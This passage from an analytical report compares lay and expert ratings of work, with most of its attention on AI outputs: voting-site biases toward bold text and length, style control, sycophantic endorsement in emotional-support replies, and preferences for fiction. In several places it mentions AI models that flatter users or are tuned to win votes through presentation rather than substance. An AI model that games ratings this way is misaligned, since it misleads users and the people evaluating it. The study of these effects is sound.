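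The two surgeons' scores distinguished the novices from the regulars, but the volunteers' scores did so on only one of three parts of the operation. After each video, the volunteers also said whether they would trust this doctor to operate on them. They said yes for 49% of the novices' videos and 52% of the regulars', and the difference was not significant. Twenty-five of the volunteers had some health-care training, for example as nurses, and their scores were slightly further from the surgeons' than those of the other volunteers.

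The test was stricter for the volunteers than for the surgeons, because Olsen and colleagues analysed the volunteers' scores separately for each of the three parts of the operation but combined the parts for the surgeons. With five people in each group, a real difference could easily go undetected. The answers about trust are more informative, because the question was simple and the volunteers answered it 1,490 times.

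*Crowd-sourced and expert video assessment in minimally invasive esophagectomy* (Ketel, Klarenbeek and colleagues, 2023) used recordings of eight keyhole operations on real patients with cancer of the gullet, cut into 64 clips of up to ten minutes. About 30 crowd workers and two expert surgeons rated each clip on a general scale of surgical skill. The same experts watched the full recordings, about three and a half hours each, and assessed them in detail with a form made for this operation.

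| | Crowd workers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Average clip score (scale of 4 to 20) | 14.34 | 14.34 |
| Lowest and highest clip score | 12.84 to 15.63 | 7.50 to 19.50 |
| Correlation with the detailed assessment | 0.19 | 0.76 |
| Correlation with the patient's blood loss | −0.39 | −0.81 |

The crowd's and the experts' average scores are identical, but a hospital that compared only the averages would miss that the crowd gave nearly every clip the same score. Averaging 30 people's scores narrows the range by itself, but the remaining variation had little relation to the experts' scores. The crowd's scores for whole operations hardly followed the detailed assessment. The experts' scores followed it better partly because the same experts filled in both forms. Blood loss is a more independent check, and the experts' scores followed it more closely than the crowd's did, although eight operations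 are too few to say by how much.

Olsen and colleagues point out that much of the earlier work, unlike their own, compared complete beginners with experts, so the gaps in skill were very wide. Lay crowds may do worse at judging operations than exercises because the surgeons are all fairly good, and not because lay people can't see their faults. The two explanations are hard to separate, since the simple tasks were usually also the ones with the widest gaps in skill.

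One study of gallbladder surgery suggests that lay people can see some faults in an operation once they are shown where to look. Before cutting, the surgeon should clear enough tissue to be sure which structures are which, a step called the critical view of safety. In *Evaluation of crowd-sourced assessment of the critical view of safety*, Deal, Stefanidis and colleagues (2017) showed crowd workers a tutorial and then clips of up to a minute that ended when the surgeon cut or clipped something. The workers scored general skill and how completely the surgeon had achieved the critical view. Five surgeons scored 40 of the clips, and the two groups' scores for the critical view correlated at 0.89.

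Both groups gave sixteen of these clips top marks for technique, but the surgeon had achieved the critical view satisfactorily in only two of them. If asked only about skill, both the crowd and the experts would have passed all sixteen. The crowd needed a short lesson and a specific question to spot the missing step. A company faces much the same problem when a well-presented market report leaves out two competitors.

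### Results that fit the explanation badly

Some lay crowds have judged a quality that they could not observe in what they read. One such quality is whether an experiment's result *replicates*, meaning that other researchers get the same result when they repeat the experiment. In *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully* (Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers, 2020), 233 people without a doctorate in psychology read short descriptions of 27 well-known findings and predicted which would replicate. Their predictions were right 59% of the time, and 67% of the time when the descriptions included the strength of the original evidence. The researchers could check the predictions against actual replication attempts instead of relying on expert opinion.

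Fourteen of the 27 findings had replicated, so someone who always predicted success would have been right 52% of the time. The gain from reading the description was small but real. The Association for Psychological Science, in *It Doesn’t Take a Scientist To See Through Implausible Research*, attributes the gain to plausibility. Surprising findings replicate less often, and an ordinary reader can tell when a finding is surprising. The description therefore gave readers some evidence about whether a finding would replicate, though only a new experiment could settle the question. Participants also tended to be too optimistic about replication, which makes raters miss more of the findings that don't replicate.

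The participants had help from experts, who had first turned the studies into short descriptions that lay people could follow, as *Can laypeople predict the replicability of social science studies without expert intervention* (Wang et al., 2022) points out. Someone without training who had to read the original papers might not have found the surprising claim.

A crowd may need to be large even when its members can see the evidence perfectly well. In Beta Catchers, a citizen-science project, volunteers mark two kinds of Alzheimer's-related damage on microscope images of brain tissue. A pilot study found that it took 30 volunteers per image to match an expert. *Embedding human judgment in crowd aggregation* (Michelucci, Onac and colleagues, 2025) traces this number to the software that combines the marks. The software uses only the distance between two marks to decide whether they refer to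 the same spot of damage, so it can count marks on two neighbouring spots as one spot, or marks at opposite ends of a large spot as two.

A person who looks at the image can usually tell in seconds whether two marks belong together. Michelucci and colleagues propose asking volunteers this question about doubtful pairs. They estimate that, with about five such questions per image, ten volunteers per image would be enough, and the total work would fall from 30 minutes to ten and a half. They have not yet tested whether ten volunteers match an expert. Even so, their diagnosis is a reason not to take a crowd's poor results as proof that its members cannot see what matters.

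Mathematics fits worst. In *Peer assessment without assessment criteria*, Jones and Alcock gave first-year mathematics students a 15-minute written test that asked them to explain properties of a function of two variables, such as whether it was continuous. Then 193 students each compared about 20 pairs of anonymous answers and chose the one in each pair that showed better conceptual understanding, without a marking scheme. Twenty mathematics lecturers and postgraduates made the same kind of comparison, as did nine social-science postgraduates who had never studied calculus. A statistical model turned each group's choices into a ranking of 168 answers.

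Two halves of the expert group, working separately, produced rankings that correlated at 0.86. The students' ranking correlated with the experts' at 0.77, which fits the explanation, since the students had been learning the material. But one student saw a danger in students marking each other's work, because at least half the answers this student read wrongly said that the function was continuous everywhere, and the people who had made that mistake would be marking the others.

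The social scientists' ranking correlated surprisingly well with the experts', at 0.64. In interviews, the social scientists justified their choices by presentation alone, whereas the experts also talked about the mathematics. One social scientist chose an answer for its diagrams and structure while admitting, "I don't really understand the maths of it". Comparing pairs may have helped. In a later exercise, Jones and Wheadon (2015) found that students judged each other's work well by comparison but poorly when they gave absolute ratings.

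Jones and Alcock suspected that the social scientists had relied on features such as length, neatness and layout. As a crude measure of length, they used the size of each scanned file, which correlated at 0.45 with both the experts' ranking and the social scientists'. File size alone cannot explain how closely the two rankings agreed, because if it were all they had in common, they would correlate at only about 0.45 × 0.45, or 0.20. Neatness, diagrams and layout could account for much of the remaining agreement, and file size may also understate the role of length.

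So the social scientists did fairly well because the students who understood more also tended to write answers that looked better. These 168 students expected mathematicians to mark their work, and the link could easily have failed if they hadn't. A student who knew that sociologists would do the marking might have spent the 15 minutes on a large, tidy diagram, and the social scientists would probably still have agreed with each other. *Comparative judgement in undergraduate mathematics* (2021) points out that assessors who merely counted the words in each answer would also agree.

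## Surface features that win lay votes

The social scientists who ranked mathematics answers by their layout could not follow the mathematics. Visitors to public voting sites for AI models are often in a similar position, because they can ask about subjects they know little about. The sites record the answers and votes, so researchers can work out which features of presentation correlate with winning.

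### From votes to a ranking

Each vote on a site like Arena records only which of two unnamed models gave the better answer, or that the visitor called a tie. One vote says little about either model, so the site combines all its votes with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. It gives every AI model a strength, β, and assumes that the chance of one model beating another depends only on the difference between their strengths:

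P(model 1 wins) = σ(β₁ − β₂), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The function σ turns any difference in strength into a probability, which is 50% when the strengths are equal. A computer searches for the strengths that best fit the recorded votes. Sites usually rescale the results so that a 400-point gap means odds of ten to one. On that scale, a model that is 100 points ahead should win about 64% of the votes.

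This assumption lets a site rank models that visitors have rarely compared directly. If model 1 is 100 points above model 2, and model 2 is 100 points above model 3, then model 1 should beat model 3 about 76% of the time, even if no visitor has compared the two. But the equation has no term for whether an answer is correct, so a high rating means that visitors often chose the model's answers, for whatever reason.

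### Adding presentation to the equation

In 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, tried to separate a model's strength from its style. (Chatbot Arena is the old name of Arena.) Their method, style control, adds a term to the equation for each feature of presentation. With one feature it becomes

P(model 1 wins) = σ(β₁ − β₂ + γ*d*)

where *d* is the difference between the two answers in that feature, and γ shows how strongly the votes go with it. For length, *d* is the difference between the two lengths divided by their sum. An answer of 520 words against one of 500 gives a *d* of 0.02, while 40 words against 20 gives 0.33, although the gap is 20 words both times. (Arena actually counts tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) The computer estimates γ and all the strengths together, from the same votes. Each strength then describes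 how often a model would be expected to win if both answers had the same length and formatting.

When Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang controlled for length, headings, bold text and lists in Arena's rankings, two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, dropped below most of the leading models of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. Length had by far the largest effect. Arena later extended the method to emoji and tone, using an AI model to label the tone of each answer. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, perhaps because some visitors ask a chatbot to make fun of them.

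### What French voters chose

Compar:IA is a site, opened by the French government in October 2024, where visitors vote on answers from AI models. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed 137,293 French-language votes in which the visitor picked a winner, covering 116 models. It excluded anything the models wrote after the vote. Zilinskas works for the site.

The table shows how a model's odds of winning change when its answer has one standard deviation (a typical-sized difference) more of a feature than the other answer. The first column covers each formatting feature alone, the second covers all five together, and the third adds length and several measures of language, including variety of vocabulary (the share of words that are different in each stretch of 50).

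| Feature | Alone | With other formatting | With length and language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headings | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% (not significant) |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% (not significant) | +2.4% |
| Length | – | – | +8.3% |
| Variety of vocabulary | – | – | +16.8% |

The figures shrink from left to right because the features tend to occur together. Answers with a lot of bold text are usually long and usually have headings and lists too. When the equation contains only bold text, the estimated effect of bold text includes the effects of these other features. Even the last column may overstate the effect, since the equation cannot include features that nobody measured.

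These figures are changes in odds, and the corresponding changes in vote share are smaller. If two answers would otherwise split the vote evenly, 19.0% better odds means winning 54.3% of votes, and 11.0% means winning 52.6%. But a slight lean that all voters share can decide a large vote. Suppose extra bold text really did raise the odds by 19.0%, and a panel had to choose between two equally good market reports by majority vote. Five independent raters would pick the one with more bold text 58% of the time, 101 raters 81% of the time, and 1,001 raters almost always.

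The full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by ten or more places in the ranking. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which formats heavily, fell 48 places, while the more concise GPT-5.3 rose 43.

Bold text correlated with winning in all 14 subjects the researchers examined. The association was strongest in politics (+63.7%), followed by law (+43.9%) and health (+36.0%), but was only +16.9% in business and economics. Most visitors would struggle to check an answer about law or medicine, so they may rely more on appearance there. However, some of the groups were small, so the order of the subjects could easily differ in another sample.

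### Is the adjusted ranking better?

Zilinskas and colleagues compared the rankings with seven tests of ability that do not depend on votes, and found no sign that adjusting for formatting brought the ranking closer to them. It should have done so if formatting only misled voters, so the adjusted ranking can't be assumed to be the true one. The broadest test, the Epoch Capabilities Index, covers 38 of the models. The original ranking correlated with it at 0.717, the ranking adjusted for formatting at 0.703, and the fully adjusted ranking at 0.635.

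The ranking adjusted for formatting did slightly worse than the original on all seven tests, although none of the differences was statistically clear. The 38 models compared also leave out some of those that matter most, such as GPT-5.3, which rose from 47th place to first on the live site in July 2026 when style control was switched on. Many people would expect GPT-5.3 to rank near the top, which makes the adjusted list look more believable but is not independent evidence for it. The researchers recommend publishing both rankings.

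One explanation is that stronger models also organise their answers better, in which case style control removes some of the credit they deserve. Length is the clearest example, because a longer answer may be more complete. On Compar:IA, an extra standard deviation of length was associated with 44.6% higher odds of winning among short answers, but only 6.3% among long ones. You would expect this if voters wanted enough information and stopped caring about length once they had it.

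Length also seems to carry some real information. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work that tried two methods of removing the influence of length from models that predict people's votes. Both made the predictions less accurate overall. On requests where people favoured the longer answer, the failure rate more than doubled.

A smaller voting experiment shows how hard it is to tell length from completeness. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave ten AI agents the same unfinished language model and had each agent train it into a working assistant. People then compared the assistants' answers without knowing which assistant wrote which. They voted online or at a conference on language models, so many of them probably knew more about AI than the public does. The longer answer won 72% of 999 decisive votes, with its share rising from 57% when it was less than 1.2 times as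 long as the other to 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long.

The 72% is a raw count that doesn't separate the effect of length from the effects of everything that came with it, so it is weaker evidence than it sounds beside the figures from Compar:IA. Some assistants wrote very little. The lowest-rated one gave answers shorter than 150 characters, or about 25 words, 21% of the time. It stayed last even after Huang and colleagues adjusted for length and formatting. Voters may well have rejected its answers for leaving out something useful.

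The experiment's estimates for individual features do not seem very reliable. In a second round, after further training, the estimated effect of length more than doubled, while the effect of bold text disappeared. The questions and most of the assistants had changed, and both rounds were small enough that chance could explain some of the difference.

Longer answers do not have a clear advantage in every dataset. In the preference dataset in *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), chosen answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940. Longer answers can also win without being better in the ways that matter. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compared AI responses on clinical cases and found that the winners were longer, but that preference was associated with lower scores on the criteria most important for safety.

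### Changing the presentation and keeping the content

Researchers cannot tell from votes alone whether voters prefer an answer for its presentation or for better content that happens to accompany it. To find out, they have to change how an answer looks without changing its content.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested one surface feature at a time. An AI model rewrote an answer to add a feature, such as extra length, then rewrote the result to remove that feature. Raters compared the two rewritten versions, so any side effects of rewriting would be present in both. Three people judged each of the 100 pairs for each feature. For every feature except vagueness, they were paid raters recruited online in the United States and Britain, who had to explain each choice.

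An AI model was told to make the answer longer and change nothing else, so the extra words were mostly padding. Raters chose the longer version only 33.7% of the time. This is good evidence that people do not like length for its own sake, at least when they can compare a longer answer with a shorter version of it. In real votes, the longer answer often says more, and a visitor comparing two quite different answers may not notice which parts are padding.

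In 2,500 examples from an existing preference dataset, when only one of the two answers used jargon, people chose that answer 54.4% of the time. When the answers differed only in jargon, they chose the one with jargon 20.9% of the time. Perhaps answers with technical terms more often came from a model that was better at the subject, and people liked those answers despite the terms. An equation fitted to the original votes would have shown a small advantage for jargon, even though adding jargon to an answer would have lost it votes.

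Raters chose the version that agreed more with the user about half the time, which shows no clear preference. But they chose the more structured version about as often as the automated judges that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested, which chose it 89.5% of the time. So raters strongly favored at least one feature of presentation when the content was meant to stay the same. However, an AI model asked to make an answer "more structured" can also put the points in a better order, which is a real improvement.

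The experiment also looked at vague answers, which touch on many aspects of a topic and explain none of them. Vagueness might be the most important of these features for a market report. But the questions needed specialist knowledge, so three of the researchers judged these pairs themselves. They generally rejected the vague versions, but the study doesn't show whether lay raters would have.

A much smaller test found only a weak preference for formatting. In *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026), two people, including the author, compared 30 pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other with headings, bullet points and bold text. They chose the formatted version 57% of the time, with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, so they may have had no preference. They agreed with each other on 53% of the pairs, close to the 50% expected by chance. Soumik excluded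 a third person, who had picked the first answer every time.

AI judges were far less divided. Four of the five that Soumik tested chose the formatted version in 73% to 97% of the same pairs. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar difference in 5,000 real comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where AI judges gave more weight to bold text than people did and less to length. A company that replaces its lay raters with AI judges might therefore swap one preference for another.

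The strongest experimental effect of length comes from practising attorneys rather than lay raters. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), attorneys compared legal work that an AI model had produced at three levels of quality. The better document was almost always longer, so the researchers had the model rewrite the weaker documents to be longer than the better ones by about as much as they had been shorter. When twelve attorneys repeated 300 of their comparisons with the new versions, the share in which they chose the better document fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

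If reversing the lengths changed nothing else, a little arithmetic separates the two influences. Let *L* be the advantage that goes with length, and *Q* the advantage that goes with everything else:

50 + *Q* + *L* = 70.3

50 + *Q* − *L* = 43.7

This gives *L* = 13.3 and *Q* = 7.0, so about two-thirds of the better document's lead was associated with its length. But Yang and colleagues did not hold the content fixed, so the longer versions may have contained more useful analysis, in which case the attorneys were right to prefer them. The result is a reason not to assume that trained people ignore length, but it doesn't prove that length misled them.

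The experiments don't settle how much formatting matters. One found a strong preference for structure, another found hardly any preference for formatting, and neither showed a lay panel the kind of work that most needs supervision. Zilinskas and colleagues suggest that a voting site show the same answer with formatting to some visitors and without it to others, which could settle much of the question.

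### Why visible cues are persuasive

Psychologists have studied two processes that could make presentation persuasive. The first depends on *processing fluency*, how easily a person takes something in. People tend to judge a statement true slightly more often when it is easy to read, for example because the print contrasts strongly with the background. The ease feels like a sign that the statement is familiar or right. A well-laid-out market report could benefit in the same way.

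Studies of scientific writing give some support to the idea that surface features win lay votes. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), participants comparing abstracts of scientific papers preferred AI-edited human abstracts 45% of the time, while unedited human abstracts and fully AI-written ones got 27% to 28% each. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) found that readers favoured AI-reworded scientific texts mainly for clarity and excitement, though for many texts they had no clear preference or liked the original better. Clear writing is a merit in an abstract, but it can mislead readers who also take it as a sign that the research is sound.

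Ease of reading cannot fully explain lay votes. On Compar:IA, standard readability formulas predicted the votes poorly once the equation included the other features. But those formulas measure things like word and sentence length, so headings would not change a page's score. The jargon experiment better supports a role for ease of reading, since technical terms make an answer harder to read and most raters rejected them.

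The second process is *cue substitution*. People asked a hard question often answer an easier one without noticing. An employee who cannot tell whether the market report is accurate may judge its accuracy by how careful it looks. Similarly, the social scientists in the mathematics study judged understanding by diagrams and structure.

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had crowd workers, experts and AI judges rate answers containing deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical errors. Anyone fluent in the language can spot bad grammar, but noticing a wrong fact takes knowledge or a search. Current AI models rarely make grammatical errors, so raters can hardly use grammar to tell answers apart and have to rely on other cues, such as length and layout.

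If raters use visible cues because they have little else to go on, the cues should matter less when raters know more. The French votes fit this prediction. Among visitors who voted after a single exchange, one standard deviation more bold text was associated with 30.1% higher odds of winning, compared with 7.4% among those who had asked at least one follow-up question. Varied vocabulary, which visitors notice only by reading, mattered almost as much in the longer conversations as in the short ones. But only 11.3% of the votes came from longer conversations, and the visitors who chose to continue may differ from the rest in patience or in the questions they ask.

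### When the cue is a fair signal

Relying on appearance is reasonable if good work usually looks better and the rater has no easy way to check it. Suppose half of all market reports are sound. If 80% of the sound ones have a clear summary and only 40% of the faulty ones do, then a report with a clear summary has a 67% chance of being sound. The summary is useful evidence, but raters who relied on it would still accept many faulty reports.

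A clear summary is much weaker evidence that a report is sound when an AI system writes every report. If half the reports are sound, and 95% of the sound ones and 90% of the faulty ones have a clear summary, a report with one has only a 51% chance of being sound. Raters who learned to trust clear summaries when people wrote the reports would be trusting them out of habit. Developers who tune their models to win votes could narrow that 5-point difference further.

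A surface feature helps non-experts judge work only if it is easier to produce when the work is good. A human analyst who hands in twelve tidy pages has probably spent several days on the subject, but an AI system can write that much in a minute about a market it has misunderstood. Bold text is as easy to add to bad work as to good. A table of current prices for all five competitors, with links to pages showing those prices, is harder to produce without doing the work, and an untrained employee can click the links to check it.

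Presentation can also be part of what the company wanted. Zilinskas and colleagues cite an analysis of 103 studies, with 12,201 participants, which found that headings, emphasis and similar signals helped people remember and apply what they were learning. If the bicycle maker's managers have ten minutes to read the report, good headings make it more useful to them, so a rater is right to give credit for the headings. But the rater can't tell from the headings whether the market-size figure covers Portugal or all of Iberia.

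## Lay and expert ratings of the same AI outputs

Suppose two market analysts give the bicycle maker's report 5 out of 10, while the five employees give it 7 on average. The analysts may have noticed that the market-size figure covers all of Iberia, which the employees missed. Or both groups may have noticed the same things, but the analysts care more about detailed tables and the employees about readable prose. The sample of employees may also be too small, and another five might have averaged 5.5.

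The employees' higher score would be an error in the first case, a difference of taste in the second and noise in the third. An error goes away when the rater learns some fact about the work, but a difference of taste remains even when everyone knows the same facts. A company may not want to remove that difference if ordinary people will use the work. Noise is variation caused by things unrelated to the work, such as a rater's mood or a careless click, and a larger panel reduces it.

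### How much disagreement noise can explain

Two panels can disagree a good deal even if they are looking for exactly the same thing, because both averages contain noise. If the scores of a single rater have an intraclass correlation of ρ, the average of *n* raters has a reliability of

*R* = *n*ρ / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.3 and five raters, this gives the 0.68 of the earlier example. Two panels that judge the same quality should then correlate at about

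√(*R*ₗₐᵧ × *R*ₑₓₚₑᵣₜ)

If the employees' average rating has a reliability of 0.68 and the analysts' average has a reliability of 0.75, the formula gives 0.71 as the highest correlation to expect between them. A correlation of 0.65 would be close to that maximum, and adding raters would probably raise the correlation. A correlation of 0.1 would mean that employees and analysts were responding to different things.

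### Emotional support

In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) compared lay and expert judgments of how an AI model answers people in distress. They had GPT-5.6 reply to about 3,000 Reddit posts in three ways: with no special instructions, as a close friend and as a licensed therapist. Then they looked at what the replies did. For example, if someone writes that a colleague ignored them on purpose, a reply can soothe them ("that must have hurt"), reframe the event ("perhaps she didn't see you"), or endorse their view ("she clearly has no respect for you").

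Endorsing is sometimes right, since some colleagues really are rude. But it can entrench a mistaken view, and it is easy to confuse with comfort because the wording is often as warm. The friend replies endorsed more and reframed less than the therapist replies, and both soothed more than the replies without special instructions.

Ninety-four lay raters, all American adults, each read one post and rated its three replies, so each of the 90 replies received about three ratings. Two people from a university's professional counselling programme independently rated 60 of the same replies. Both groups used a checklist of nine behaviours, three each for soothing, reframing and endorsing, and marked whether each behaviour was present and how strong it was.

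| | Soothing | Reframing | Endorsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity of the lay majority | 86% | 67% | 60% |
| Specificity of the lay majority | 59% | 80% | 86% |
| Intraclass correlation of one lay rater | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Agreement between the two experts (kappa) | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Agreement between lay and expert averages (kappa) | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Agreement to expect if noise were the only problem | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.34 |

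The first five rows come from the study. The last row applies the formula above to three lay raters and two experts, treating their kappas as reliabilities, so it is only a rough guide.

The lay majority caught 18 of the 30 cases (60%) in which both experts had marked some form of endorsement. With so few cases, the true rate could easily be between 42% and 75%. The range should probably be wider, because one reply could supply up to three of the cases. The experts also agreed only moderately about endorsement in general. Counting only the cases they both marked leaves out the doubtful ones, so the lay majority might do worse on a full set.

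Chi and colleagues describe the result as a blind spot in evaluation by user preference, but it may have a less alarming explanation. On endorsing, the lay average agreed with the expert average about as well as would be expected from two panels this noisy if both were looking for the same thing. The observed agreement of 0.41 can exceed the expected 0.34 because all these figures are estimates from small samples. If the lay intraclass correlation were really 0.19, the top of its uncertainty range, the expected agreement would be 0.49. More of a gap remains to be explained on soothing and reframing, although both groups judged those behaviours more consistently.

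A larger panel could show whether the misses on endorsement were noise. If the raters worked independently and all 30 cases were equally hard, each rater must have caught about 57% of them for a majority of three to catch 60%. A majority of 25 such raters would catch about 75%. But if most people misread the twelve cases that the majority missed, a panel of 25 would miss them too, and its wrong answers would look more reliable because more raters stood behind them.

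The lay raters also scored how helpful each reply was, from 0 to 4. Friend replies averaged 2.87 and therapist replies 2.78, and the study treated differences below half a point as equal. The raters noticed some difference in style, since they identified the role the AI was playing 48% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. But the friend replies agreed with the user's explanation of events only 13 percentage points more often than the therapist replies did, so many pairs had no such difference to notice. The similar scores therefore don't show that the raters overlooked the endorsement, or that they saw it and didn't mind. The experts didn't rate helpfulness, and they might also have found the two kinds of reply about equally helpful.

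Other evidence suggests that taste plays some part. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), people rated AI advisers as more sycophantic (too eager to agree or please) than human ones, with averages of 5.68 and 4.81, but still preferred the AI's advice. If users of emotional support are similar, many may recognise that a reply is agreeable and like it for that reason. A clinician might object, but pointing out the agreement to such users wouldn't change their votes.

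AI judges matched the experts better than the lay panel did. Two models from different companies, using the same checklist, reached kappas of 0.63 and 0.65 with the experts' average on endorsing, compared with 0.41 for the lay raters. Part of that advantage could arise because a panel of three lay raters is very noisy. By the formula, a lay panel would need about 46 people per reply to reach a reliability of 0.8 on endorsing.

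These lay raters were all reading about someone else's problem. People who have just been ignored by a colleague may judge a reply that takes their side quite differently. The study also did not track whether endorsement made anyone feel worse later.

### Fiction

Taste matters more in fiction, where it's hard to say what would make a preference mistaken. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes imitated 50 well-known authors in passages of up to 450 words. Three AI models from 2024 got the same instructions, including 20 sample excerpts from each author. The writers and 516 college-educated general readers then judged the passages, but no writer judged their own work. Each judge saw one human passage and one AI passage, without knowing which was which, and chose the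 better written one or the one closer to the author's style.

In a second round, the researchers *fine-tuned* one of the models, GPT-4o, by training it further on the complete works of 30 living authors, one author at a time. The table shows how often each group chose the AI passage.

| | Trained writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Better writing, AI with instructions only | 27% | 57% |
| Closer style, AI with instructions only | 29% | 51% |
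| Better writing, fine-tuned AI | 58% | 70% |
| Closer style, fine-tuned AI | 74% | 80% |

The percentages in the first two rows are converted from the study's odds ratios, which are the odds of choosing the AI passage divided by the odds of choosing the human one. For example, the writers' odds ratio for quality was 0.13.

The general readers hardly agreed with each other. For the AI with instructions only, their kappa was 0.08 on quality and 0.10 on style, while the writers reached 0.41 and 0.58. Noise may well explain the 51% on style, because if general readers mostly guessed, their choices would split about evenly whatever the writers thought.

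Noise cannot explain the 57% on quality, though. Guessing pulls a group's choices towards 50% but not past it, and with 516 readers, the preference for AI was far too consistent to be luck. So these readers shared a slight preference, opposite to that of the writers.

Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, reported majority votes from the same 28 writers and 131 lay judges, with three writers and five lay judges on each pair of passages. The lay majority chose the AI passage for quality in 56% of 150 pairs, almost the same share as in the larger study. But with 150 pairs the margin of error is about eight percentage points, so this result alone would not show that lay people had a preference. The writers' majority chose the human passage in 82.7% of pairs.

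After fine-tuning, the writers' majority chose AI for quality in 62% of 90 pairs and the lay majority in 69%, not a significant difference. The larger study, with more judgments, did find that general readers still favoured AI by a wider margin than the writers did. But the gap was much smaller than before fine-tuning, because the writers had switched to preferring AI.

#### What the judges said they liked

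The lay judges in the 2026 study explained their choices mostly by how easy a passage was to read, saying that it flowed well or was better organised. When a passage moved them, they said so without identifying what in the text had moved them. The writers' explanations were longer, at 126 words on average compared with 79, and more often quoted particular lines. The writers discussed the narrator's point of view, what a character was thinking and whether an image suited the theme.

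One lay judge, reading an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was known for very long sentences, asked, "Why are the sentences so unbearably long". Holding the long sentences against the imitation was an error if the judge was choosing the passage that sounded more like Wallace, and seeing a page of his writing would probably have corrected it. If the judge was choosing the better-written passage, the judge just disliked long sentences, as many people do.

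The change after fine-tuning suggests that the writers may have objected partly to recognizable signs of AI writing. Chakrabarty and colleagues ran all the passages through AI-detection software, which flagged 97% of the AI passages from the first round but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. In the first round, the writers were much less likely to choose a passage with a high detection score, while the score mattered far less to general readers. Clichés accounted for about 16% of this effect among the writers, and for almost none of it after fine-tuning.

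So the writers reacted to habits of AI prose that most general readers either didn't notice or didn't mind, and we can't tell which from the votes. Someone who didn't notice that an image was worn out might think less of the passage once it was pointed out, but a reader who noticed and enjoyed the image anyway has not made a mistake.

#### More readers and fewer stories

A much larger study also found that general readers like AI fiction. A team at Villanova University had 1,682 readers judge six stories, three written by people and three that an AI had written based on those, according to the Beijing newspaper 新京报 (*国外一项研究显示，AI生成小说的沉浸感更受欢迎*, 2026). Mehrotra (*Study finds readers rate AI-written stories higher*, 2026) reports that the readers often rated the AI versions higher, at least until they learned who had written them.

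With so many readers, the preference is unlikely to be noise among raters. But there were only three human stories, and if one of them happened to be dull, adding more readers would not correct for that. The study by Chakrabarty and colleagues had fewer readers but 150 pairs of passages in its first round, so it is better evidence about AI fiction in general. It also had expert judges.

If a reader's rating changes when only the author label changes, part of the rating is not based on the text. This effect might not be very reliable. In *Know Your Author* (2026), about 250 readers rated short fiction, and their average ratings were 4.72 with a human label, 4.52 with an AI label and 4.37 with no label. The differences were not significant, although a study of that size could miss a small effect.

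#### Do lay readers and experts have different tastes?

Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) tried to measure taste directly in *The Reader is the Metric*. They took five existing collections, with 1,471 stories and 101 readers in total, and calculated 17 features of each story, such as sentence length, variety of vocabulary and how much the mood changes. For each reader, they trained a small statistical model to predict which of two stories that reader would rate higher. They then sorted the readers into two groups by the features their models relied on, without using information about who was an expert.

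The groups still largely matched the raters' expertise. One was mostly lay readers, whose ratings depended more on sentence structure, vocabulary and ease of reading. The other was mostly critics and professional writers, whose ratings depended more on range of themes, sentence rhythm and emotional tone. Literature students fell into both groups.

The neat split into two groups suggests that the ratings reflect taste rather than chance, but it may also partly reflect two kinds of story, because each collection had only one type of reader. Critics judged stories from *The New Yorker* against AI stories, for instance, while business students judged film synopses. A feature can predict someone's ratings only if it varies among the stories that person read. Fitting the same models to lay and expert ratings of the same stories would settle this, and the passages from the imitation experiment would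 make that possible.

If experts and general readers differ only in taste, whether experts should be the standard depends on whom the work is for, and a publisher with a general readership has some reason to follow the general readers. The bicycle maker can't make the same argument about its market-size figure, because the figure is wrong even if its employees like it.

### News summaries

Summaries lie between these cases, because some of their qualities are matters of fact. SummEval, a 2021 dataset, contains 1,600 summaries of 100 news articles by 16 computer systems. Three experts with a background in summarisation research and five Mechanical Turk workers rated every summary from 1 to 5 on four criteria. *Coherence* is whether the sentences fit together, *consistency* is whether the summary is true to the article, *fluency* is whether each sentence is well formed, and *relevance* is whether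 the summary keeps what is important.

*Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) and *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, 2026) recalculated how well the two groups agreed. Both used Krippendorff's alpha, which is interpreted like kappa but can handle several raters and ordered scores. A negative value means raters disagree more than they would by chance.

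| | One expert against the other two | Crowd median against expert median |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| Consistency | 0.75 | −0.35 |
| Fluency | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Relevance | 0.42 | 0.06 |

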